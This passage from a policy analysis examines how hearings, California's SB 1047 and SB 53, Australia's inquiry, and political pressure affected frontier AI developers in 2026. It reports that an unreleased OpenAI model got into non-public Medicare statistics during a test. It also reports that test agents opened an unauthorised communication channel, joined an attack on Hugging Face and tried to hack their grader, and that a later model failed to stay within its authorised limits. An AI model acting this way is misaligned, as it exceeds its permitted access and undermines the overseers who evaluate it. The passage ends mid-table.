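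The restriction on Fable between 12 and 30 June, by contrast, was formal, whether or not a court would have upheld it, because Commerce claimed a legal power to require a licence. Conner sees a contradiction between this and the order's promise not to create licensing. But the order limits only what the framework authorises, so the framework can be voluntary while Commerce stops a model under another law.

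Developers may find this combination harder to plan for than an ordinary licence, where applicants usually know what evidence to submit and who will decide. Under the present arrangement, a company can share its model early, pass the tests and still lose it after a complaint from a competitor or partner. Conner adds that secrecy would make favouritism hard to detect. For example, officials could approve one political party as a trusted partner before an election and leave out the other.

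Two cases in one month are not enough to prove that a lasting licensing system exists. Better evidence would come from a developer that refused a request and launched anyway. In Britain, where the government has no special power over frontier models, Anthropic reportedly declined tests twice in a month. The closest American example is also Anthropic, which Sacks says refused to fix or withdraw Fable before Commerce sent its letter. If he is right, officials issued an order as soon as the company refused their request, though the order concerned a reported security flaw in a model already on sale. OpenAI agreed to its request, so nobody knows whether officials would have issued an order to stop a launch.

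## What do committee hearings change?

A committee hearing cannot by itself stop a company from training or releasing an AI model. Legislators can question witnesses, demand documents and draft a bill, but a release becomes illegal only if the legislature passes a law or an agency uses a power it already has. In the United States, both chambers of Congress must pass the bill, and the president can veto it. Hearings can still affect developers indirectly, by revealing information, pushing agencies to act or shaping a later law.

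### What a committee can do

Most witnesses come voluntarily. If one refuses, a US committee can issue a subpoena, which is a legal order to testify or hand over documents. The Rio Times' *US Democrats' Committee Chairs Take Shape* (2026) explains that the chair usually holds this power and also decides which bills reach a vote. On the House Oversight Committee, the chair only has to consult the senior member of the other party before issuing a subpoena. The National Law Review's *Congressional Oversight Following the Midterm Elections* (2026) describes this requirement as hardly a limit.

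Witnesses who lie to a committee can face prosecution, so their testimony deserves more weight than a press release. But a committee can't enforce a subpoena alone. If a witness ignores one, the chamber can refer the case to the Justice Department, which may decline to prosecute. The chamber can also go to court, but that may take years, and a developer could release several models in that time.

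Committees sometimes publish records that outsiders would not otherwise see. In November 2026, the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee released licensing records showing that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May, though none had shipped by then (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

Companies may also change their conduct before a hearing. In the weeks before Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified in December, the company announced that some overseas cloud providers would have to verify the location of its chips. The Commerce Department had tightened its rules in November, and Congress was considering stricter ones, so the hearing was probably only one reason for the announcement.

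### Patrols and alarms

In 1984, the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz compared routine oversight to a police patrol and complaint-driven oversight to a fire alarm. A committee on patrol inspects an agency regularly, even if no one has complained, while a committee that relies on alarms waits for a company, an interest group or a member of the public to report a problem. According to *Efficacy of Congressional Oversight* (Ban and Hill, 2025), McCubbins and Schwartz argued that legislators who want to be re-elected prefer alarms because alarms direct them to the problems that voters and interest groups care about most.

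MacDonald (2023) found that since the late 1980s the House Energy and Commerce Committee has paid much less attention to what agencies do and more to the policies themselves. A fall in routine oversight like this doesn't prove that Congress has lost control of an agency.

Relying on outsiders to report problems works badly when only the developer can see them, as is often the case with an unreleased model. Regular checks would need testers with ongoing access to these models, and a committee that asked the testers for results on a fixed schedule.

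General discussions of AI are a poor substitute for committee hearings. A House Oversight subcommittee held a roundtable in April 2026, soon after Anthropic announced Mythos. AP's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026) reports that members raised subjects including chatbots in federal offices, the war with Iran and human extinction. It mentions no decision that came out of the roundtable.

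### Do agencies change after a hearing?

A 2002 congressional hearing on delays at NHTSA, the US vehicle safety agency, had mixed results. After failures of Firestone tyres killed more than a hundred people, Congress ordered the agency in 2000 to build a database of safety defects and to require tyre-pressure warnings in new cars. NHTSA was late with both, and a House subcommittee criticised the delays in February 2002. The agency finished the first phase of the database within the year. It also issued a tyre-pressure rule in June 2002, but a court struck the rule down for requiring too little, and the agency was still writing a replacement in September 2004.

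Feinstein (2018), in *Congress in the Administrative State*, looked for a general pattern in cases like this. He collected 14,431 criticisms of federal agencies made between 1991 and 2012 in inspectors' reports, lists by Congress's auditors and newspaper editorials. For each one, he checked whether Congress held a hearing on that agency and subject within a year, and whether the same kind of criticism recurred in the year after that.

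Committees don't choose their subjects at random, so a simple comparison would be misleading. Feinstein therefore matched each of the 5,202 failings that led to a hearing with one that didn't. Each pair came from the same two-year Congress and subject area, and was as close as possible on nine other measures, including press attention and the political distance between the agency, the committee and Congress.

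Failings recurred in 33.3% of cases with a hearing and 40.9% of cases without one, a difference of 7.6 percentage points. At that rate, hearings would stop about eight of every 100 failings from recurring. For the most politically sensitive subjects, which include writing regulations, the estimated difference was slightly smaller and too imprecise to rule out no effect. Rules for AI would belong to this group.

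Matching can't remove every difference between the two groups. Feinstein acknowledges that he couldn't measure how much a failing mattered to donors or to particular legislators. The study overstates the effect of hearings if committees pick problems that agencies are about to fix anyway, and understates it if they pick the problems that are hardest to fix. The outcome measure is also rough, because a problem counts as solved if critics stopped mentioning it.

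He also found that committees were most likely to hold hearings when Congress could credibly threaten the agency with a new law. The measured effect therefore comes mainly from cases where that threat was credible, and it may be smaller on subjects where Congress is deadlocked.

Ban and Hill studied a narrower problem with a better measure. Federal agencies make some payments that they shouldn't, or in the wrong amount, and both parties want fewer of these. Using data from 2000 to 2021, the researchers estimated

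R = a + y + βH + γT

where R is the percentage of an agency's payments that are improper. The term a allows for lasting differences between agencies, and y for anything that affects all of them in a given year. H is 1 in a year when the agency testifies about improper payments and 0 otherwise, and T is the number of years since it last did so. The coefficient β therefore measures the immediate effect of a hearing, and γ the change in each later year.

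The estimate of γ is about −0.1, so five years after a hearing the rate would be about half a percentage point lower than it would have been without one. The average rate rose from 4.0% in 2005 to 5.9% in 2021, despite dozens of hearings and several new laws. A second method, which avoids a known bias in studies where hearings happen at different times, gave imprecise results and no sign of a substantial effect.

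Selection bias seems less serious here, because earlier changes in an agency's rate didn't predict whether Congress would call it to testify. Together, the two studies suggest that hearings make agencies somewhat more likely to fix a problem. A committee that pressed the White House to publish its framework for testing AI models might get it sooner, but wouldn't be certain to.

### When companies testify

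The results for agencies may not apply to companies, because agencies depend on Congress for their money and legal powers and most companies don't. Research on companies has mostly been about share prices.

In *Market reactions to non‐market strategy*, Ridge, Ingram and colleagues (2019) found that companies' shares did better than expected around the time the companies testified. They argue that investors see an invitation to testify as a sign of political influence. Walton College's *How Investors React to Congressional Testimony* (2019) adds that the gains were larger when a senior executive spoke at length, and even when legislators were hostile.

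A University of Texas thesis, *A source of new information?*, reached the opposite conclusion. It covered 99 companies that testified in 117 hearings on business regulation between 2000 and 2005. Their shares fell on average. The falls were largest for politically sensitive firms and for Senate hearings. The studies cover different companies and years, which may explain the disagreement. Neither study measured whether a company delayed or changed a product.

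Hearings may also affect staff. Axios' *The dos and don'ts of congressional hearings* (2023) warns executives that their words can hurt sentiment among employees as well as customers and shareholders. But nobody seems to have measured whether AI researchers leave a company, or work differently, after its chief executive testifies.

### Sam Altman in 2023 and 2025

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave Congress two very different views of licensing within two years. On 16 May 2023, he told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that the government should create an agency to license AI development above a certain level of capability, with the power to revoke the licence of a developer that broke its safety standards. He also said OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start in the next six months, which gave the public some information about the company's development schedule.

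The subcommittee's leaders, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, published a framework for a licensing law that September, but Congress did not pass one. President Biden's executive order that October did not require a licence either.

At a Senate Commerce Committee hearing on 8 May 2025, the chairman, Ted Cruz, asked Altman how harmful it would be for the United States to copy Europe with a heavy-handed system of prior approval. Altman said it would be "disastrous". The question was loaded, since the EU doesn't require prior approval for general-purpose models, but Altman was rejecting something close to what he had proposed in 2023.

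Within days, House Republicans proposed a ten-year ban on states enforcing their own AI laws. They had probably been working on it before Altman spoke, so the timing is weak evidence that he influenced them. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the ban. In September, Cruz introduced a bill that would let AI companies apply for waivers from federal rules, an idea he had announced at the hearing.

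Neither of Altman's positions became federal law. Hawley and Blumenthal later wrote a different bill, which would set up a federal programme to test advanced AI. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that they were still asking for a vote on it in September 2026, 40 months after their hearing with Altman. The hearings may have changed the debate, but the slow progress on regulation that followed did not delay AI. OpenAI released GPT-4o, GPT-5 and many other models during those months.

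### Two bills in California

California's legislature went further, and its committees changed the law that developers eventually had to follow. Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024. It covered models whose training cost more than $100 million and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Before training one, a developer would have needed a written safety plan and a way to shut the model down completely. The bill would also have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage.

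SB 1047 placed duties on developers before training as well as before release, so it could have affected the building of successor systems, although it did not require a licence.

The Assembly Appropriations Committee made the most important changes in August 2024. It removed a proposed state agency for frontier models and the criminal penalties for lying about safety plans. Developers would have to take "reasonable care" instead of giving "reasonable assurance" that their models were safe. The committee also limited the attorney general's power to seek penalties before harm occurred, and it protected people who spent less than $10 million adapting someone else's model.

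OpenAI opposed the bill even after these changes, while Anthropic said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The legislature passed it at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He objected that its rules depended on a model's size and cost, not on whether the model was used in a risky setting. Smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous, he argued, and he thought the bill might give the public a false sense of security.

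Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice, and they published their report in June 2025. Wiener added transparency rules based on the report to a new bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, a year after the veto.

| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Required before training; published with redactions | Large developers must publish one |
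| Serious incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | Yes |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Dropped |
| Ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models | Yes | Dropped |
| Yearly outside audit | Required from 2026 | Dropped |

SB 53 also requires large developers to send state officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The officials can therefore learn something about a model before its release, but the law doesn't let them block the release. A developer must publish a report on a new model by the day it deploys the model, which would delay the release only if the report took longer than the other preparations.

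SB 1047 was vetoed almost eight months after its introduction, and SB 53 was signed almost nine months after its own. From the introduction of SB 1047 to the signing of SB 53 took 600 days, or almost 20 months, and SB 53 took effect three months later. If each lead on Epoch AI's capability index lasted the median of 49 days, the lead would change about 12 times in 600 days.

Although the rules were delayed, no developer is publicly known to have delayed a release because of either bill. OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, while SB 1047 was awaiting Newsom's decision, and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the day he signed SB 53. The companies may have changed their internal plans without saying so.

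### Australia's inquiry into the Medicare breach

On 18 June 2026, during a test, an unreleased OpenAI model got into non-public statistics held by Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the government by emailing a publicly listed address on 10 September, 84 days after the breach, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). OpenAI said the model had not accessed any personal health records.

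A joint committee of Australia's parliament, which was already holding an inquiry into AI, questioned OpenAI in Sydney on 6 October. Altman declined to appear. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, apologised and promised that OpenAI would notify victims immediately in future, even if it had only partial information. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon also agreed that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's own email.

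Some of the changes that Kwon described came before the hearing. OpenAI had apologised publicly the week before. It had also begun monitoring its models in real time during tests, which let it warn New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'*. Earlier public anger and OpenAI's own review of its incidents probably did more to bring about these measures than the hearing did.

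The companies' statements about future law are a more traceable result. Kwon told the committee that OpenAI would support mandatory disclosure, and Anthropic said it was open to the idea (*OpenAI, Anthropic tell Australia they would welcome data breach rules*, The Straits Times). Two years earlier, Kwon had written OpenAI's letter opposing SB 1047. The Australian government was already considering a reporting law, and the companies will find it harder to resist one after speaking favorably of it in public.

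Australia also shows how easily a government can leave a committee's advice unused. In 2024, after an eight-month inquiry, a Senate committee recommended a new AI law that would treat general-purpose models as high-risk, according to TechRepublic's *Australia Views OpenAI, Meta, and Google LLMs as High Risk*. When OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach almost two years later, it could still decide whether to tell anyone.

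There is no sign that the hearing delayed a model. Some of the measures could slow development slightly, because they use computing power that OpenAI could use for other work. Kwon said that the share of computing power going to alignment had risen to a "low double-digit percentage". OpenAI was also using about 7,000 specialised chips to search its records for more incidents, at a cost of over $500,000 a day.

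### Which committee gets AI?

Members of Congress still disagree about who should write an AI law, and several committees have a claim. The Senate Commerce Committee has been working on a bill, and the Senate Banking Committee questioned Nvidia about chip exports. Zoe Lofgren, who is likely to lead the House science committee from January 2027, told FedScoop that AI would be among her legislative priorities (*House Democrats plot to make Trump's science cuts 'more difficult'*).

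Committees compete over witnesses too. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) quotes Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, complaining that his committee was left out of interviews with Huang and Nvidia's top lawyer. He said the exclusion might delay getting to the truth about how restricted chips reached China.

A bill can be slowed when its subject falls under several committees, because the speaker of the House may refer it to all of them. Suppose a bill on AI testing goes to three committees, and each needs six weeks for hearings and amendments. This takes 18 weeks if they work one after another. They can finish in six by working at the same time, but somebody then has to reconcile three versions. The speaker can set deadlines, though senior chairs may resent them.

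One proposed solution is a House select committee created specifically for AI. Solender reports that Representative Ted Lieu privately suggested a bipartisan one to Democratic leaders. As of October, Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker in January, had not ruled it out. Lau and colleagues cite a Semafor report that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against the idea to protect their committees' jurisdiction.

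In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen backed a joint committee of both chambers, but on 1 December he lost the contest for Democratic leader to Chuck Schumer, who had not taken a position on the idea. Three days later, the Associated Press reported that lawmakers still hadn't decided whether to create a new Senate committee.

A new committee would speed up a bill only if it had the power to send bills to the full chamber. Many select committees can investigate and make recommendations, but the permanent committees keep control of the legislation. A new committee without that control would add expertise and publicity, but also another stage to the legislative process.

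Feinstein's research also suggests that overlapping committee authority can improve oversight. If only one committee oversees an agency, it may ignore failings it would rather not expose. He therefore recommends giving several committees authority over the same agency, so that another can act. The same overlap that slows an AI bill could lead to closer oversight of CAISI or the Commerce Department while the bill is delayed.

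Settling the dispute over committees wouldn't guarantee a law. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported in September that neither party had united behind a plan and that President Trump opposed new restrictions. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, where Democrats will have 56 seats. If legislation stalls or Trump vetoes it, Democrats could still use hearings and investigations to pressure companies, according to MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress*.

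While Congress debates new rules, developers can keep releasing models under the existing ones. A developer with a finished model may release it early, before any new rules take effect.

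## Does the political climate change what developers build?

Political opinion can affect AI research before any law passes, most directly when the government funds the research. Official reviews in the United States in 1966 and Britain in 1973 found early AI work disappointing, and public funding fell after both.

### Two reviews and the cuts that followed

The American review covered machine translation. By the mid-1960s, US agencies had spent about $20 million on it, largely in the hope of reading Soviet scientific papers. In 1964, the Defense Department, the CIA and the National Science Foundation asked the National Academy of Sciences for advice. The academy set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), chaired by John Pierce of Bell Labs.

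The committee report *Language and Machines* (1966) said that machine translation was slower, less accurate and about twice as expensive as human translation. The government already had enough human translators. The report recommended support for basic research on language, as well as for tools to help human translators. Most American funding for machine translation then ended, and few groups in the country worked on it for the next decade.

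John Hutchins, a historian of machine translation, criticised the committee in *ALPAC: the (in)famous report* (1996) for considering only the US government's needs, mostly translations from Russian. He agreed that its report had a large effect. But the sponsors already had doubts when they asked for advice, and Georgetown University's project, one of the biggest, had lost its funding in 1963. Research also continued in Canada and Europe, and the US Air Force began using the translation system Systran in 1970.

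Britain's Science Research Council, which funded much of the country's AI research, asked the mathematician Sir James Lighthill to review the field. His 1973 report divided it into practical automation, computer models of the brain, and work on general-purpose robots meant to connect the two. He thought the first two were worthwhile but doubted the third. He argued that programs that solved toy problems would fail on realistic ones because the number of possibilities to search grows too fast. The council cut its support, and AI research survived mainly at a few universities, including Edinburgh. Large-scale public funding returned in 1983.

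Historians disagree about how much Lighthill's report mattered. Jon Agar, in *What is science for?* (2020), found that the council had given the supposedly independent review early guidance. The report may therefore have partly justified cuts officials were already considering. In *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (2023), Thomas Haigh argued that the wider AI community kept growing during the 1970s, so the British cuts were not part of a general collapse.

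Both groups of researchers depended on public money and had few customers to turn to when it ran out. Today's leading developers depend much less on public money. Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by June 2026 and still held about $131 billion of it, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi's close reading of the company's share prospectus. Such a company could lose government contracts after a critical report, but the report alone could not end its research. Politics is more likely to affect the company through the laws it expects, the views of its investors and staff, and its access to land and electricity.

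### From deregulation to alarm

American politics favoured fast development in 2025. President Trump repealed his predecessor's AI order in January and promised in his July AI Action Plan to remove rules that held developers back. The public was less enthusiastic. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 50% of Americans said they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, up from 37% in 2021. In a Gallup survey that spring, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development.

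Public concern was widespread before 2026 but had little effect on federal policy. In July 2026, a break-in gave politicians and executives a specific incident to discuss. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of about 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to work separately. The agents found an unauthorised way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to La Tercera's *Dario Amodei pide bajar la velocidad de la IA*. Close to 700 agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* reports that the agents also tried to break into the program that was grading them.

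On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited the attack in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for slower progress in AI capabilities. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind endorsed it within 48 hours, but Trump called fear of AI a "hoax". China's government also rejected the call, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The company leaders were therefore asking for restraint that the two most important governments refused to require.

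Local opposition to data centres had been growing for longer. Data Center Watch, a research project that tracks these disputes, found that it blocked or delayed $98 billion of American projects in the second quarter of 2025. In November 2026, some voters decided on data centres directly in referenda. In a note introducing Littlejohn's *Society Is Not Software*, the publisher takes those referenda as a sign that voters want a slowdown. That may read too much into them, because people can oppose a data centre over noise, water or electricity bills without having a view on how fast AI should improve.

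Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the same elections. Johnson (2026) says in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that a broad backlash against AI, data centres and Silicon Valley's influence partly defined the campaign. Hakeem Jeffries had said in September that AI regulation would be a top priority for a Democratic House. Concern extended beyond his party. Littlejohn, of the conservative think-tank American Compass, argues that people who want to transform society should bear the burden of proof because it is easier to break things than to repair them.

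The new Congress doesn't sit until January, so it can affect developers in 2026 only through their expectations of what it will do.

### A political dispute with one developer

Anthropic had already faced a more direct political risk in February 2026, when the Defense Department wanted permission to use its models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 27 February to agree, and when it didn't, he said he would designate it a supply chain risk. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department that night.

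The designation is meant for suppliers whose products could let an adversary sabotage or spy on government systems. It can keep a company out of defence contracts and stop other contractors from using its products in that work. Anthropic sued in March, filing in two courts because the department had relied on two different laws. The company said the government's actions could cost it billions of dollars in revenue that year.

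On 26 March, a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures challenged in her court, finding that the government had probably retaliated against Anthropic for its public position. On 8 April, an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation under the other law while it considered the case. The two rulings left Anthropic excluded from Defense Department contracts but able to work with other agencies. Neither was a final decision on whether the designation was lawful.

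There is little sign that the dispute changed what Anthropic built. The company announced Claude Mythos Preview in April and released Fable 5 in June. Its revenue for the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. A developer that earned most of its money from the government might have had to give in.

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

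Anthropic changed its safety policy three days before Hegseth's deadline. Since 2023, its Responsible Scaling Policy had committed it to pause training more capable models if its safeguards were not good enough for them. A new version, effective 24 February 2026, removed that commitment. Anthropic would now consider a delay if it thought both that it was ahead of its competitors and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

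The company's main argument was that it would not make the world safer if it stopped while less careful developers continued. It also gave the political climate as a reason, saying that government action on AI safety had been slow and that policymakers had turned towards competitiveness and growth. OpenAI had made a similar allowance for competition in April 2025, when it said it might adjust its safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

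Anthropic refused to change the contract terms that the Defense Department wanted changed, which weakens the suspicion, based on the timing, that the new policy was meant to appease the department. The policy didn't speed up any particular model, as far as anyone outside the company knows, but it did remove an obligation that might have stopped a later one.

### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI delayed work after its agents attacked Hugging Face. In August, it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward. On 28 September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release publicly in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

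This stated reason is specific enough to explain the decision without politics. A model that ignores its limits can harm customers and expose its developer to lawsuits under any government. But OpenAI made the decision two months after the break-in and two weeks after its chief executive endorsed slower progress, so another incident would have been especially embarrassing. The political mood may have made the company more cautious about a fault it might otherwise have tried to manage after release.

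In *AI #196*, thezvi notes that OpenAI had released two newer models, Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2, by late November. Shelving one version therefore didn't stop OpenAI from finishing the next, and users who would have had GPT-6.1 in October probably waited only weeks for something at least as new.

### Anthropic postpones pretraining

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would start pretraining its next model in January instead of November. He said the extra time was for protecting the model's weights from theft and improving its alignment, and that no particular incident had caused the delay. Anthropic would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January.

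Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that Anthropic was also moving more than 100 technical staff into safety and security work, on top of dozens it had already moved. They included some of the most senior people working on capabilities. Unless Anthropic replaces them, this could slow development for longer than the six weeks.

The company also paused the general release of new frontier models until its classifiers became better at detecting misuse. This delay is separate from the one in pretraining, although some news reports combined the two. In a passage Johnson quotes, Amodei added that Anthropic had limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and improved its monitoring.

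Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Safety research is exempt. The wait probably delays capabilities research by much less than two weeks per model, since researchers can keep using the previous one. If a new model appeared every six weeks, they would be without the latest one a third of the time, but would lose only its improvement over its predecessor during that time.

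Anthropic said in its share prospectus, filed on 26 October, that it had delayed pretraining of a new frontier model for more than a month, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. The company said it did so to protect weights and other intellectual property from theft, and did not mention alignment. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical essay, treats this as the same delay that Amodei announced five weeks later. If it is, Anthropic made the decision before the elections on 3 November, so the Democrats' victory can't have caused it, though the company may have expected them to win.

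The prospectus also seems to conflict with the idea that Anthropic would slow down alone. thezvi thinks the company would admit outside evaluators on its own but expected the rest of its pacing plan to apply across the industry. In September, Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) had made the same point about Amodei's first essay. According to thezvi, the prospectus even describes using AI to improve AI as necessary to keep up with rivals. Anthropic evidently accepts a delay of weeks on its own, but a longer slowdown still depends on its competitors.

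### Can outsiders check the delay?

Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see pretraining begin. Anthropic also decides when its security is good enough to continue. The 14-day wait has a similar weakness, because the company decides what counts as safety research.

The New Indian Express compares this with the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963. The treaty prohibited nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, where other countries could detect them, but allowed them underground, where they were harder to detect. A data centre training a successor looks much like one answering questions. Cloud suppliers may be able to notice a very large training run, as Carpenter and Ezell suggested, but Google and Amazon, which supply Anthropic with computing power, also own shares in it and so have little reason to publicise a broken promise.

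The prospectus is better evidence than an essay because a false statement in it can bring legal penalties. For this reason, Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic probably postponed something. It is unclear how long the model would have been delayed anyway, for example because the chips or data weren't ready.

Anthropic has responded by giving what it calls employee-like access to several outside organisations, including METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. These evaluators could in principle see both the training schedule and how staff use new models. But thezvi argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that developers have not given evaluators all the access they promised, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property. An evaluator also can't order a company to keep its promise.

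### Do the warnings protect incumbents?

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, argued that the regulation Amodei wants would benefit large developers, which can afford many lawyers and would help write rules that keep newcomers out. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he also complained that Amodei said a lot about controlling AI but nothing about controlling the officials who would regulate it. The economist George Stigler made the general argument decades ago that industries often seek regulation and shape it for their own benefit.

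This concern has some basis, since theories of approval predict longer reviews for newcomers. But a start-up that builds products on other companies' models might not have the duties that apply only to frontier developers. The barrier would mainly affect companies trying to train frontier models themselves, which already takes enormous amounts of money.

Amodei replied to part of this criticism in the essay. He wrote that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution, and he opposed using a federal law to weaken states' rules or companies' liability for harm. Those positions would expose Anthropic to more legal risk, which a company seeking only protection would probably avoid. But Anthropic would still have the advantage of being able to afford compliance.

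Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, to $106.45, according to an Associated Press report carried by the television station WPXI. Tech Trenches notes that the stock was joining a set of global indexes at the close of trading, which forced index funds to buy it. The rise therefore shows very little about whether investors liked the delay, though critics could take it as evidence that safety announcements help the company's image.

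### What came out in the meantime

Google offered customers several alternatives. Freedom Bunker counts four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. The last was Gemini 4 Neon, which Google said led an independent index of coding agents. Constantin reports that on 29 November, the day before Amodei's essay, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for Gemini's progress. Google DeepMind's leader had supported Amodei's first essay in September, but there is no public sign that Google followed Anthropic in postponing a model.

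Anthropic also kept releasing models for much of the autumn. Claude Opus 5.5 came out on 22 September, ten days after the first essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 followed on 9 November. Tech Trenches concludes that the products Anthropic was selling that quarter arrived on time.

The postponed training run will still matter commercially. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. The six-week delay is about 86% of the median lead on Epoch AI's capability index, so it could be expensive if it also pushed back the release and no rival waited. Amodei called the delay very substantial, since the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

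He gave a larger example in October, writing that Anthropic had held back Mythos from February to June and probably lost a significant part of a several-month lead. The company did so under an administration that opposed new restrictions, which weakens the idea that it took the autumn's political mood to make Anthropic wait.

### How fast Anthropic was developing

METR examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff between 12 August and 29 October. It estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The plausible range was 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). On Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index, the increase since October 2025 was 1.9 times.

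At that rate, Anthropic makes 1.9 years of progress, by the old standard, in one year. If it stopped all capabilities work for six weeks, it would still make about 1.7 years of progress in the other 46 weeks. The actual loss should be smaller, because Anthropic postponed only pretraining and can keep improving models it has already pretrained.

METR also identified three unreleased models whose training runs ended between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Including them makes the acceleration much clearer. thezvi explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could argue that the pace had not changed apart from one jump with Mythos. Release dates can therefore be a poor guide to whether a developer is slowing down.

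The estimate has serious limits. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Before the report came out, Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. In a statement quoted by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the removal, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He accepted that removing them made METR's work harder to check.

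METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's recent speed-up. It very tentatively attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the company's use of AI in its own research. If that is right, local limits on data centres would not remove the main cause, though they could still slow progress by limiting computing power. Restrictions on internal use address the cause more directly, but Anthropic's 14-day wait is probably too short to have much effect.

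### Release, training and investment

Politics has probably had its largest effect on when models are released. In June, the government directly delayed models from Anthropic, using export controls, and from OpenAI, by request. In the autumn, the companies chose to wait and gave safety reasons. The risk of another public scandal may also have influenced them, but no company said so. The known delays lasted weeks or a few months.

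The evidence that politics has delayed the start of training is weaker. Anthropic's delay is the clearest known case, but the threat of theft would be a good reason to wait whichever party controlled Congress. The delay may even have influenced politics, rather than the reverse. Amodei described Anthropic's strategy as showing that responsible practices are possible and pressuring the rest of the industry to copy them, so the delay was partly an attempt to change the political climate. If other developers postpone training after the new Congress meets, there will be a stronger case that politics affects this stage too.

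There is no sign so far that politics has reduced total investment. Anthropic sold $81 billion of shares on 19 November, 16 days after the elections, in the largest initial public offering on record. Since late 2025 it has committed to spend at least $417 billion on chips and servers, according to Yeni Şafak, and it owes the money whatever happens to its business. Its agreements with SpaceXAI alone will cost about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is ready. A company that delays a training run still has to pay for the computers, so it has a strong reason to use them for something else.

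Other companies also planned to invest more. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned capital spending of about $725 billion for 2026, up 77% from the year before, according to a Financial Times tally, and Amazon and Alphabet later raised their plans. Still, investment might have grown even faster in a friendlier political climate, and companies made many of these commitments before the alarm of the summer. Local opposition may also have moved or delayed some data centres, but a developer that loses one site can often build on another.

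## Should frontier models need a government licence before release?

Members of Congress have introduced several bills that would give the government more power over frontier models than the voluntary framework does. Some would require a review before release, some would let officials stop a model only in an emergency, and one would ban certain systems. Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

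### The live proposals

| Proposal | Trigger | Reviewer | Time limit | Power to refuse | Internal deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
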